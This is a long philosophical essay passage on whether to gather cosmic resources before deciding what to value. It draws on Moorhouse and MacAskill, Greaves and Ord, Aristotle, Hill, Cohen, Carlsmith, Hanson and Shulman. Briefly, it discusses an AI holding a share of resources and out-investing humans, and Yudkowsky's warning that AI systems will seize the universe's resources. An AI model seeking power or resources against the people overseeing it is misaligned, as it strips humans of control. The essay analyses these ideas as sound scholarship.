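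Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a view "easygoing" if many different futures would come close to the best one, and "fussy" if very few would. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in the solar system, with almost no suffering and Earth restored to a natural paradise. Most people would probably think this about as good a future as one could hope for. But on a linear view, it is worth almost nothing compared with what was possible. The same is true of a civilisation that fills the Milky Way, which would achieve only one 20-billionth of the available value. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They stress that someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble.

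On linear views, value depends on how people use resources as well as how much they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are probably far better than nearly all others, so a mostly great future would have to put most resources to something very close to the single best use. This complicates the 99-to-1 argument, because a group could win 99% of the universe, use it for things that are merely pleasant, and produce only a tiny fraction of the value it could have. Advocates of acquiring first can treat this as a reason to reflect carefully before using their resources. It is also a reason not to measure success by shares of resources, even on the most acquisitive view.

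Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are also fussy, even though they seem to suit people who would settle for the common-sense utopia. If the limit is on the value of the whole universe, humanity can change the total by only a tiny amount, and the view is linear in practice because a very short piece of a curve is almost straight. To avoid this, a view has to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, and the limit has to be fairly low.

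The value of extra resources also depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose we score them separately, with a ceiling on the good, and the common-sense utopia reaches at least half of that ceiling. Suppose also that a civilisation has spread to all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars and uses one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources, a whole star system's worth, for something terrible. If bad things count as heavily as good ones, they cancel at least half of the greatest possible good, so the vast civilisation falls short of the mostly great future that one solar system had already achieved. This kind of view gives a positive reason to stop expanding, because value rises quickly with resources, levels off and then falls as each extra star adds hardly any good and another chance of something going wrong.

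Alternatively, we could subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling to what is left. This gives an easygoing view, but it has an odd consequence. If millions of galaxies of suffering exactly balanced millions of galaxies of happiness, then on this view adding one small utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Ceilings also face more general difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the value of saving lives has a ceiling, then for some number of people it is better to save that many with a given probability than any larger number with a probability 1% lower.

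Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing. They may be right, and their argument makes satiable views harder to defend. But it does not make the acquire-first strategy neutral, because it is a moral argument, perhaps a good one, and the strategy's advocates told people with satiable views that they could join before anyone had settled such moral questions.

An older objection is that people don't have satiable values. Rawls supposed that the people choosing behind his veil of ignorance would care very little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. In Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, Anthony de Jasay objected that this treats income like a pair of climbing boots, which a person needs to get up the mountain but has no reason to own twice. He thought this was a fair description of how saints regard salvation, but that ordinary people enjoy what they buy and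 are never indifferent to having more, even if they want it less intensely once their needs are met. That seems right about everyday purchases but is less convincing at the scale at issue here, since a person could easily want a larger house and have no wish for a 21st galaxy.

### Security for people who want little

An advocate of gathering first can accept the whole table and still argue that people with satiable views should gather resources, because extra resources would insure them against losing what they have. Bostrom's agent with one precious planet had the same reason to gather more.

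How much extra is worth holding as insurance depends on the danger. Suppose a group needs one-billionth of all resources, and any store of that size has a 10% chance of being lost to accidents. If the group keeps ten such stores far enough apart that an accident at one does not affect the others, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. The ten stores together take up one hundred-millionth of all resources. Gathering the rest could improve the group's chances by at most one in ten billion, so it would not be worthwhile if the gathering itself carried any larger risk. Insurance against accidents therefore gives people a reason to own several times what they need, but not to own as much as they can.

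Rivals are more dangerous than accidents because they can attack all ten stores together. Security against a rival depends on relative strength, so a group that wants very little may have to match a group that wants everything. This is the best reason for people with modest aims to acquire resources first, but it applies only if someone else is racing to acquire them. If every party could be held to a limit, people with satiable views would lose nothing they cared about, while people with a proportional view would lose nearly everything.

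### Who has most at stake

The remaining defence of the strategy concerns what an undecided person should do, given that moral views disagree about the value of resources. Many philosophers recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. The person multiplies how strongly each view favours an option by her credence in that view (how confident she is that it is true), and adds up the results. A view with little credence can then decide the matter if a great deal is at stake on that view. If extra galaxies are enormously valuable on the proportional view and merely useless on the satiable one, it seems that she should acquire them.

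*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares the Total View, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with a view on which only already existing people count. In its example, people can settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start the process, the present generation must accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. If both views give the same value to a change in an existing person's wellbeing, the gain from settlement on the Total View is 100 million times the loss on the other view. A credence in the Total View of about one in 100 million is then enough to make settlement the better choice. With only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, the ratio is still about fifty to one.

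The assumption about existing people matters a great deal, because the conclusion depends on how one converts the units of one moral view into those of another. The earlier gamble also shows this. Suppose someone is equally confident in the proportional and satiable views, and having everything counts as 1 on both. The sure share then has an average value of about 0.5 and the gamble has a value of 0.01, so she should take the sure share. If we change only the conversion, so that the two views agree about the first twenty galaxies and disagree only about the rest, having everything is worth a billion on the proportional view and 1 on the satiable view. The gamble then wins by almost 10,000 to 1, and it would still win if her credence in the proportional view were only about one in ten million.

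Moorhouse and MacAskill found the same sensitivity when they compared two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If every view gives the same value to the difference between extinction and the best feasible future, the cautious plan is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If each view's values are scaled to have the same overall spread, the plans are nearly equal in value. If the views are matched in pairs on the matters where they seem to agree, the ambitious plan is much better.

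They still think unbounded views should usually count for more when every option is better than extinction. One of their reasons comes from astronomy. Around the 1920s, scientists began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose every view must give the same value to the best feasible future. Then, in choices about things of a known size, someone who learned this would have had to cut the weight she gave to unbounded views to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. But the alternative is strange too. If the views agree about the value of a single life, the same discovery made colonising space matter a billion times more on the proportional view, although nobody had offered a new argument for that view.

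Critics of the stakes argument object to this feature because it lets one view dominate the others by assigning larger values. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose that an undecided person should imagine her moral views as people bargaining with each other. Each view gets a share of her resources equal to her credence in it, and they make a deal only if both sides gain. In one of their examples, a donor is torn between wanting more people to be born and wanting fewer. If she gives half the money to a fertility charity and half to contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Both sides would rather spend everything on malaria nets, so they agree to that.

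Kaczmarek and colleagues choose between possible deals by multiplying together what each side gains compared with having no deal, and picking the deal with the largest product. If everything matters ten times as much on one view, all the products become ten times larger and the same deal wins. Someone with a 10% credence in the proportional view might then spend a tenth of her resources on expansion, but the size of the universe would not justify spending the rest on it. Kaczmarek and colleagues do give a view more influence over a choice that is unusually important on that view, compared with the other choices the person will face, but the view then has less influence over those other choices. Holders of proportional views might trade with holders of satiable views in a similar way in the compromises that Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses.

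Greaves and Ord take the objection seriously. A tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful should not control anyone's behaviour, however much value the theory assigns to it. They think space settlement is more like insuring a house, which is sensible even though a fire is unlikely. An honest inquirer should probably give the Total View and its close relatives at least 1% credence, and few people find settling space repugnant. Greaves and Ord still say it would not be unreasonable to reject the whole method because of results like theirs.

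Even if the method is sound, it does not follow that an undecided person should gather as much as she can, because the stakes on the negative view also grow with the universe. Greaves and Ord showed that the Total View overwhelms rivals whose objections to settlement stay below some fixed size. They mention a "Reverse Total View", which would not be overwhelmed, but dismiss it as completely implausible since it treats every happy life as a loss. The view that expansion multiplies suffering is harder to dismiss, and its objection also grows with every new settlement. If a galaxy counts for as much on the negative view as on the proportional one, the sum for a large enough universe favours gathering only if she has more credence in the proportional view. If suffering weighs ten times as heavily, she needs more than ten times as much credence in the proportional view. So before she can work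 out whether the stakes favour gathering, she has to judge how good and bad lives compare, which is one of the questions she meant to leave until later.

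## Moral views that value restraint or particular things

The value curves treat resources purely as a means and leave out how gathering them affects the group and the things it already has. On some moral views, these effects are the main problem, because a group can lose something important by acquiring resources even if it never misuses them.

Imagine a lakeside village of 400 people who farm and build wooden boats. Together they own $20 million and 20 square kilometres of land. A benefactor offers them $2 billion and 2,000 square kilometres. The new land is empty, so nobody has to move, and the villagers can take as long as they like to decide how to use the money and land. The only condition is that they reorganise themselves to manage it.

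Any large owner would face a similar condition. Suppose the villagers now settle their common affairs in one three-hour meeting a month. If their business grew in proportion to their property, they would need 300 hours of meetings a month, nearly twice the hours of a full-time job. Even if it grew only tenfold, they would need 30 hours. So before anyone had decided what the money was for, they would appoint managers, surveyors and accountants, take many of them from the farms and boatyards, and pull down the old meeting hall to make room for offices.

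### Wealth without a purpose

In *Politics*, Aristotle asked whether getting wealth is part of running a household. He thought some of it is, since a household needs food and tools. But he considered possessions to be instruments, and wrote that "the instruments of any art are never unlimited, either in number or size". A doctor, for example, wants as much health as possible for a patient, but only as much medicine as that requires.

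Aristotle also explained how people lose sight of this limit. Families at first traded what they had too much of for what they lacked, and stopped when they had enough. Long-distance trade made coins convenient, and people could then trade just to get more coins, which has no natural stopping point. Aristotle blamed the confusion on people being "intent upon living only, and not upon living well". Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means, and they turn even courage and medicine into ways of making money.

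Applied to the acquire-first strategy, his argument runs:

1. Wealth is a stock of tools for living well.
2. The purpose of a tool determines how many of them are worth having.
3. So people cannot tell how much wealth is worth having without some idea of the life it is for.
4. The strategy directs them to gather as much as they can before they settle that.
5. So it takes away their means of telling when to stop.

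A farmer in the village can tell when the barn holds enough hay because the hay has to last the winter. Someone managing 2,000 square kilometres with no stated purpose has no such standard and can only compare this year's total with last year's. The villagers have therefore lost their way of judging how much is enough, even though they have not yet spent anything.

An advocate can answer that someone who postpones choosing a purpose has not mistaken wealth for the purpose. Aristotle also accepted that every art pursues its own end without limit, so his argument limits acquisition only when combined with his belief that a good life belongs to a household or city of some definite size. That belief is close to a satiable view. His argument shows that "as much as possible" is a sensible instruction only for people whose purpose has no limit, but it does not refute the proportional view.

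### What sort of person sees only resources

In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1983) began with a wealthy man who bought a house with a flower garden and a huge old avocado tree. The man disliked the upkeep and wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill asked what sort of person would do that.

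Hill thought there was something wrong with a person who would destroy a garden or a redwood grove, even if destroying it brought as much benefit as keeping it and the rights of people and animals were evenly balanced. He denied that plants have rights, and he thought that appeals to God's will or to intrinsic value were too controversial to settle the matter. He compared the case to a grandson who pretends devotion until he inherits and then secretly spits on his grandmother's grave. The spitting may harm nobody, but we can still learn something about the grandson from it.

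Hill's main argument concerns humility:

1. The chief obstacle to humility is self-importance, the habit of measuring everything by how it affects oneself and one's own circle.
2. People overcome it by learning to care about some things apart from their usefulness.
3. Someone who sees all of nature that cannot feel merely as a resource has probably not learned this.
4. So that person probably lacks something that humility needs.

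Hill considered the objection that this argument begs the question, since humility requires us to value nature for its own sake only if nature deserves it. He answered that the link between humility and valuing nature is psychological. He accepted that there may be exceptions, and he did not call indifference to nature a vice in itself or blame people for it. In a later paper, he made the stronger claim that valuing nature properly is an essential part of a virtue he called appreciation of the good. Frasz (1993), in *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, thought that Hill's idea of humility is clearer when connected with another virtue, openness.

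Hill meant the argument to cover people who calculate that the redwoods should be saved, if they care only about the benefits to people and animals. It would therefore apply to villagers who leave their new forest standing only to keep it available for whatever they later decide. Calling a hillside "flexible influence" treats it the same way, since the term describes the hillside by what its owner could turn it into.

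But a surveyor can put a price on a hillside and still enjoy walking there. Whether years of managing land as a stock of options make people less humble or less grateful is an empirical question, and Hill offered conjectures rather than data. If he was right, the village has a problem even if the forest survives, because the people who decide what the forest is for will be people whose character has suffered.

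### Keeping a good thing when a better one is available

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thought there would be some reason not to replace his own Oxford college, All Souls, with a better one, simply because All Souls already exists and is valuable.

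His central argument has three steps:

1. People can value a friend or an old building as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of good it contains.
2. Someone who would exchange it for anything slightly better does not value it in that way.
3. So valuing an existing thing properly involves some reluctance to replace it, which only a sufficiently better replacement can overcome.

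In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) put this as an inequality. Replacement is justified only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* is the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight given to the existing thing. If the village hall is worth 10 and gets an extra weight of 3, the villagers should replace it only with something worth more than 13.

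The offer gives the villagers no value for *y*, because they would be exchanging the hall for the means to have something else and have not decided what. An advocate could estimate that, with a hundred times the wealth, they could probably build something worth 1,000. If so, they should give up the hall, so Cohen's bias does not by itself justify refusing the offer. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, reports that Cohen declined to say how much weight the bias should get against other considerations. Carlsmith, in *On green*, considers this the important question, and thinks people should often accept a replacement if it is better after accounting for the drawbacks of the change.

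Bader found deeper problems with treating the bias as extra value. Once a replacement exists, it gets extra weight too, so villagers who were right to dread losing the hall may have to be glad afterwards that they lost it. The result can also depend on the order of events. Suppose the villagers could build a hall worth 12 or one worth 14, and only the second is good enough to replace the old hall. If they wrongly build the first, it gains an extra weight of 3, and the hall worth 14 no longer beats it. Bader suggested instead that existing things have a status that people must respect. This fits the intuition better. It also strengthens the objection to the offer, because a large enough estimate does not automatically outweigh respect.

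Others have tried to explain the intuition without a special rule favouring what exists. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts by their results can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A new hall would then start at a disadvantage, however well the villagers built it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to things through long familiarity, and that breaking an attachment hurts. Attachment also explains why people sometimes want to restore what they have lost, which a rule about existing things cannot do.

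On Quigley's account, attachment to a lost thing fades as people get used to what replaced it. Suppose the villagers pull down the hall in the first year and spend sixty years reflecting. In the second year they have a strong reason to rebuild it. By the sixtieth, hardly anyone remembers it, and the reason has almost disappeared, although nobody has argued against it. A long period of reflection, which is meant to give every view a fair hearing, therefore weakens views that rest on attachment.

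Quigley also defends the disposition to form attachments, building on Cohen's brief remark that people must accept some things as given. A person who is always looking for a slightly better spouse has more options than one who is content, but probably a worse marriage. Much of the value of contentment comes from not making the comparison. This is a problem for a strategy that recommends keeping choices open, because some people would be happier if some matters were settled.

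McPherson extends the same idea in *Existential Conservatism*. Cohen had called the wish for mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". McPherson explains this by arguing that people can make meaningful choices only against a background of things they already appreciate. If everything can be reshaped, they have nothing left to guide the reshaping. The villagers can reply that they will go on loving their families and their lake while they decide, which is true as long as the reorganisation leaves them enough of what they love.

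### Communities that depend on being small

A villager might not care about the hall and still object to the offer, because she values the life that goes on around it. Her argument is:

1. The village is valuable partly because everyone has a say in its affairs and knows the others, and because one person can build a whole boat.
2. An organisation that manages a hundred times the resources cannot keep those features.
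3. So what she values ends with the reorganisation, whatever the villagers decide afterwards.

McPherson's account of the philosopher Roger Scruton helps explain why this matters to people. Scruton held that "our greatest need is for home", and that people have obligations to family and place that they never agreed to, because family and place raised them before they could agree to anything. A boatbuilder may feel bound to take an apprentice because someone once taught her. If she and the other builders become land managers instead, the skill can disappear in a generation. The village can buy boats from elsewhere, and perhaps pay someone to study the old ones, but money cannot restore the unbroken line of teachers.

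The reorganisation also affects who makes the later decision. Thakkar (2025) argues in *Aristotle on Moneymaking* that Aristotle failed to carry his criticism of moneymaking through the rest of his political theory, because he thought of a political community as a particular arrangement of offices. On that conception, a village that replaces its monthly meeting with salaried managers has become a different community. The villagers postponed their choice so that they could make it together, but the meeting where they would have made it no longer exists by the time they are ready.

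The second premise is the questionable one, because a community can grow by dividing. A hundred villages of 400 people could each keep a monthly meeting. This would please someone who values small communities in general, but it would do much less for the boatbuilder, who values this particular one. The hundred villages would also still need some way to manage what they own in common.

### Carlsmith on green and yang

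Carlsmith tries to describe what these views share. He borrows a scheme from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which, as he reads it, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to sum up, but he associates it with nature, tradition and humility, and with "yin" (receptiveness and letting things be) as opposed to "yang" (active, controlling effort). His model of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* who lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

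People who do not share the green outlook often take it as a warning that we know too little to interfere, that interfering would violate someone's rights, or that we are too weak to succeed. Carlsmith thinks green includes all three concerns but goes beyond them. He asks the reader to imagine cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber. This feels to him like a failure of respect for something he did not make, and his discomfort does not come from the tree's usefulness or from any belief that it is conscious. He admits that he cannot define this respect and that it might not survive reflection.

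Green involves respect as well as a warning about ignorance or weakness. People who had gathered enough knowledge and power could safely ignore the warning, but they would have more opportunities to fail to show respect. Carlsmith also thinks people enjoy encountering things they do not control, as in love, conversation and surfing, and that a future in which people could design everything might lose some of this.

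In the essay that follows, Carlsmith describes "attunement", a receptive kind of attention that can change a person's sense of what matters without giving them any new facts. One of his examples is the novelist Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's music but came to love it after visiting the ruins of Tintern Abbey. If people learn what they value partly in this way, then villagers who lose their lake and workshops before deciding what to want also lose evidence that could have helped them decide.

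Carlsmith also criticizes green severely. He thinks it often leads to passivity, too much reverence for the way things are, and too little ambition. Le Guin hoped for a society with a modest standard of living and a low, constant birth rate, which had learned not to destroy itself or its neighbours. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for something far better. He also objects that people can't get guidance from nature, since lumber-cutting and cancer are as natural as redwoods. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in radical change, and that the wrong sort of green could lead people "catastrophically astray".

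Carlsmith's criticism of yang begins with writers who worry about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander fears that unrestrained competition will destroy everything people value, and proposes putting a "Gardener" in charge of the universe. Carlsmith replies that anyone powerful enough for that job could also become a Stalin. He sees a similar problem in Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that AI systems will seize the universe's resources. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's view, every capable agent, including humans, wants to seize those resources, and the AI systems are bad only because they want them for the wrong things. People who reason this way lose one of their main reasons to distrust those who seek power, which is that seeking power is often a bad sign in itself.

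That suspicion applies to the acquire-first strategy, which recommends seeking power before anyone knows what it is for. But Carlsmith does not think all power is suspect. People need it to cure diseases and protect their children, and he sees a great difference between trying to become a dictator and being willing to accept power that comes without ethical problems. The villagers could fairly claim to be doing the second, since they did not ask for the land and would not be taking it from anyone.

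### What an advocate can answer

The simplest reply is that a restrained community can own wealth and leave it unused. Aristotle himself supports this with a story about the philosopher Thales, who was mocked for being poor. One winter, expecting a large olive harvest, Thales cheaply hired all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios, and at harvest time he rented them out at whatever price he liked. Aristotle says this showed that philosophers can be rich if they want to, but that "their ambition is of another sort".

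This largely answers Aristotle's argument about limits, since someone who can make a fortune and then lose interest still knows what enough is. But Thales already knew what he wanted to do with his life. The reply also helps answer Cohen's argument if the villagers can accept the wealth without pulling anything down. It does not help the boatbuilder, because somebody still has to deal with the boundaries, fires and taxes that come with 2,000 square kilometres of unused land.

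Advocates of acquiring first could also offer her Christiano's arrangement, in which AI systems would manage the land while the villagers kept their meeting and went on building boats. This would answer most of the objection about time and organisation. However, the villagers would still have to supervise a manager whose business is a hundred times larger than their own, or trust it without understanding what it does. The arrangement also would not satisfy people who think leaving things unowned is good in itself. For example, a monk who has vowed poverty breaks his vow by owning a fortune, even if he never touches it.

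Another reply is that attachment to what exists can protect injustice. Suppose ten old families control the village pasture and the boatyards accept only sons as apprentices. A daughter who wants to build boats may welcome the upheaval. Yudkowsky makes this complaint in a short story that Carlsmith discusses. A character called the Lord of Dark says that wizards talk of balance when they do not want to bother helping the poor. Bushnell (2022) adds in a doctoral thesis that people whose practices conflict will value the same institutions differently, so a bias towards the status quo cannot reflect what all of them value.

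The reply is directed at Cohen's view and the boatbuilder's. Cohen anticipated it by limiting his conservatism to matters other than justice. McPherson doubts that questions of justice can be separated so neatly from the rest, because Cohen also thought justice should remove the effects of luck on what people have, and much of what people inherit and cherish is theirs by luck. The ten families may see their pasture as a heritage while everyone else sees it as an unfair advantage. Still, the villagers can admit daughters to the boatyards without accepting $2 billion, so the injustice is a reason for reform but not for a hundredfold expansion.

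The reply does not answer Aristotle's reasoning about limits or Hill's about humility. Aristotle's own example shows, though, that a community can want only moderate wealth and still acquire it in monstrous ways. He thought a well-run household had a limit to its wealth, but he counted slaves as part of that wealth and called war a natural way to acquire people he believed were meant by nature to be ruled.

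An advocate can also return to the argument from security, since small and particular goods need defending too. The village may need a flood wall, a doctor, or a lawyer to stop a mining company, and faster-growing rivals may overtake it. Carlsmith notes that even conservation can take a great deal of yang, or active control. The last two northern white rhinos, for example, live under guard. This is a strong answer to Cohen's view, which is about keeping what one has. Aristotle could accept it too, because defence is a purpose, and the villagers can use it to judge roughly how much they need.

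Defending the boatbuilder's village with a flood wall would take some money and a few summers of work, and would leave the monthly meeting as it was. If safety required the whole $2 billion and the organisation to manage it, she would lose the village she wanted to defend. Neither case affects Hill's argument, because people can build a wall around something they love or something they regard as stock.

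## How competition for resources favours some values over others

A village that builds only the flood wall it needs can still end up with a shrinking share of wealth if its neighbours keep expanding. Suppose two farming cooperatives start with equal wealth, and each earns 4% a year on what it owns. The first reinvests three-quarters of its income, so it grows by 3% a year. The second reinvests half and spends the rest on long holidays and a bird reserve, so it grows by 2%. After *t* years, the second cooperative's share of their combined wealth is 1/(1 + (1.03/1.02)<sup>*t*</sup>). Its share falls to about 27% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500, even though nobody has attacked its members or convinced them that holidays and birds are worthless.

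The members of the slower cooperative may not mind falling behind. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of losing to a competitor. In the first, the losers gradually lose the resources they started with and die out. In the second, they survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, but control an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. The slower cooperative has lost only in the second way, since 500 years of 2% growth have made it about 20,000 times richer. But such growth cannot continue forever. Once the two cooperatives have to bid for a fixed amount of land, the one with 1% of the money will probably get very little of it. Bostrom also doubted that a group in this position could hold off its competitors in the long run.

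### Spending on the present

Christiano noticed a similar problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the essay that contains the 99-to-1 argument. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1% on shaping the long-run future, while humans spend a tenth of their 99% on it and the rest on other things they care about. The AI then makes about one-eleventh of the total investment in the future, so it ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

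Christiano expected the AI to gain this advantage only once, and thought the majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. This is reasonable if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow. If they instead reinvest a tenth of each year's income, the gap widens every year. If both sides earn 4% a year, the AI would own as much as all the humans after about 130 years.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, thought Christiano's answer was too easy, because people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term. By then, even a one-time loss could have deprived them of much of what the universe had to offer. But some people who spend on the present are not making a mistake by their own standards. A woman who thinks her main duties are to her children and her valley has good reason to spend her income on them, and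 people who think as she does will have little influence over the distant future.

### Strategies that some people cannot copy

Spending on the present was the last of the eleven possible failures that Christiano listed. He thought the most important was that people might be unable to build AI systems that share their aims. If every powerful AI maximises paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Institutions could cause a similar problem if they work best when they pursue simple measures of success. Values also change between generations, so a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could do little to bring them about. Christiano worried less about this, because our own values came from many such changes. He also considered that much of humanity's influence might come through simulated civilisations, but saw no obvious reason why this would make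 the assumption fail.

The other failures depend more directly on what people value. In a talk called "Can goodness compete?" (July 2025), Carlsmith gave a list that overlaps with Christiano's. Between them they describe these disadvantages:

- People who care about human beings have to keep them alive. A rival that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on.
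- If an AI acts on someone's wishes, a rival can defeat it by changing those wishes. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with each other, but few would want to.
- Some values are easier to spread. It may be easier to persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible than to win them over to something subtler.
- A minority that does not mind destruction can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority has no way to copy this.
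- Reckless people can use dangerous methods that cautious people have to avoid.
- Some values are easy to write down precisely. People or AI systems with such values can more easily agree on an explicit compromise and work together.
- Scrupulous people will not lie, cheat or steal. They may also reject the most effective strategy because it involves suffering or tyranny.
- Those who do not care what their successors value save the cost of controlling it.
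- Those who never stop to reflect save time, even if reflection would have shown them that they were wrong by their own standards.

The slower cooperative has a scruple of this kind if its members refuse to plough the bird reserve. But a scruple is a disadvantage only against rivals who lack it. Carlsmith admitted that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for one that would beat ours, while real competitors may have scruples and weaknesses too. He also doubted that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. To show that restraint is a disadvantage in general, a critic needs to identify a process that puts restrained competitors at a disadvantage whoever their rivals are.

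### Hanson's race to the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson described such a process in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists travel between "oases", resource-rich places such as stars. They send out "seeds", craft that can land at an oasis, build a colony and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

Let *R* be the resources a colony can use for seeds, *C* the amount each seed takes, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. On average, the colony produces *G* = *R*/(*CA*) successful daughter colonies if the oases ahead are unoccupied. Suppose it can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, which gives it ten daughters. Another colony sends its 1,000 seeds faster, so that only one in 500 survives. It has two daughters, but they are further ahead. A third colony sends its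 seeds so fast that it has only one daughter, and its line would die out if it sent them any faster.

The third colony's descendants lead the race. Hanson showed that this holds generally. If colonists at the front could increase in number, some of them could trade a little of that increase for more speed and pull ahead. At a stable front, *G* therefore equals 1, and colonists must spend everything they have on keeping up. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In *The Great Filter*, he also writes that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered.

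In this model, a colony that pauses to enjoy its star, or leaves half of it alone, falls behind even if no one dislikes restraint. But the model assumes that colonists have varied values, act independently and keep racing for many generations. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that a similar set of assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

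### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, gave the strongest reply to this kind of pessimism. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts, whose values Carlsmith calls locust-like, want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies available and only then use their resources to create happy lives.

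Unlike the Locusts' probes, the Eudaimonians' probes have to carry instructions about what to do in the end. But both kinds need an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would add perhaps a billionth to the data on board. Data is a small part of a probe's mass, so the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, which is a delay of about four days at close to the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars, or a few collisions, would matter far more.

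The instructions could just tell the probes to obey later orders, sent out behind the frontier, without describing a happy life at all. The Eudaimonians would then be following the acquire-first strategy exactly.

However, even a tiny handicap would be decisive in an endless race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them and take nearly everything beyond. Shulman answered that the race has an end. Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only the galaxies within some billions of light-years.

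Shulman also considered the danger that copying errors, like those in living things, would change the probes' purpose. Over many generations, some probes might lose the instruction to stop and so outcompete the rest. But computers can keep several copies of their data, compare them and correct any errors, which makes a significant mutation far less likely than in animals or plants.

The Eudaimonians would burn resources to spread faster only as long as this increased the amount they could eventually use for good lives. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached. Shulman thought that if the two civilisations divided the universe evenly and wasted little, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had taken everything. One reader objected that such a plan takes great foresight and self-control.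 Another replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

The physics mostly supports Shulman. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how fast a civilisation could send probes if it could turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, they travel at √(1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>) times the speed of light. With 27% of the mass in probes, they reach 96% of light speed. Reaching 99.9% would leave only about 4.5% of the mass for probes, so the civilisation would send about a sixth as many for a gain of less than 4% in speed. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely go. Sandberg concluded that the energy spent on speed would be very small compared with what the probes could reach.

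He did find one way to waste almost any amount of resources. When rivals have reached the highest practical speed, one of them could launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of arriving first. He also warned that groups far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements, so they need good rules before they separate.

Hanson thought competition selects only weakly against settling down. Colonists who have fallen far behind can stop racing and develop the place where they are, and even a moderately developed oasis takes fewer resources to defend than to conquer. Long after the front has passed, a region therefore belongs mainly to the leading colonists who left settlers there. This helps the Eudaimonians, but only because their ancestors took part in the race.

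### People who cannot wait until afterwards

Shulman's plan works for the Eudaimonians because they can postpone the happy lives they value, which are just as good if they begin after the race for resources. But someone with a restraint-valuing view, who thinks people should leave some stars untouched, cannot take those stars apart first and respect them later.

If she sent probes to claim and guard stars without using them, the probes could not build more probes, so she would reach only as far as her first launch. She also cannot make up for sparing nearby stars by concentrating on remote, lifeless places, which may be the easiest to take without harming anyone. The quickest way to get them can be to use up places closer to home first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive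 in 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years by the direct route, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from neighbouring stars.

A more moderate person who wants to leave most of the universe untouched might agree to use a millionth of it to protect the rest. Sandberg's figures suggest that a small fraction could achieve a lot. This compromise fails only for people who think taking resources is wrong in itself, or who object to what taking them involves.

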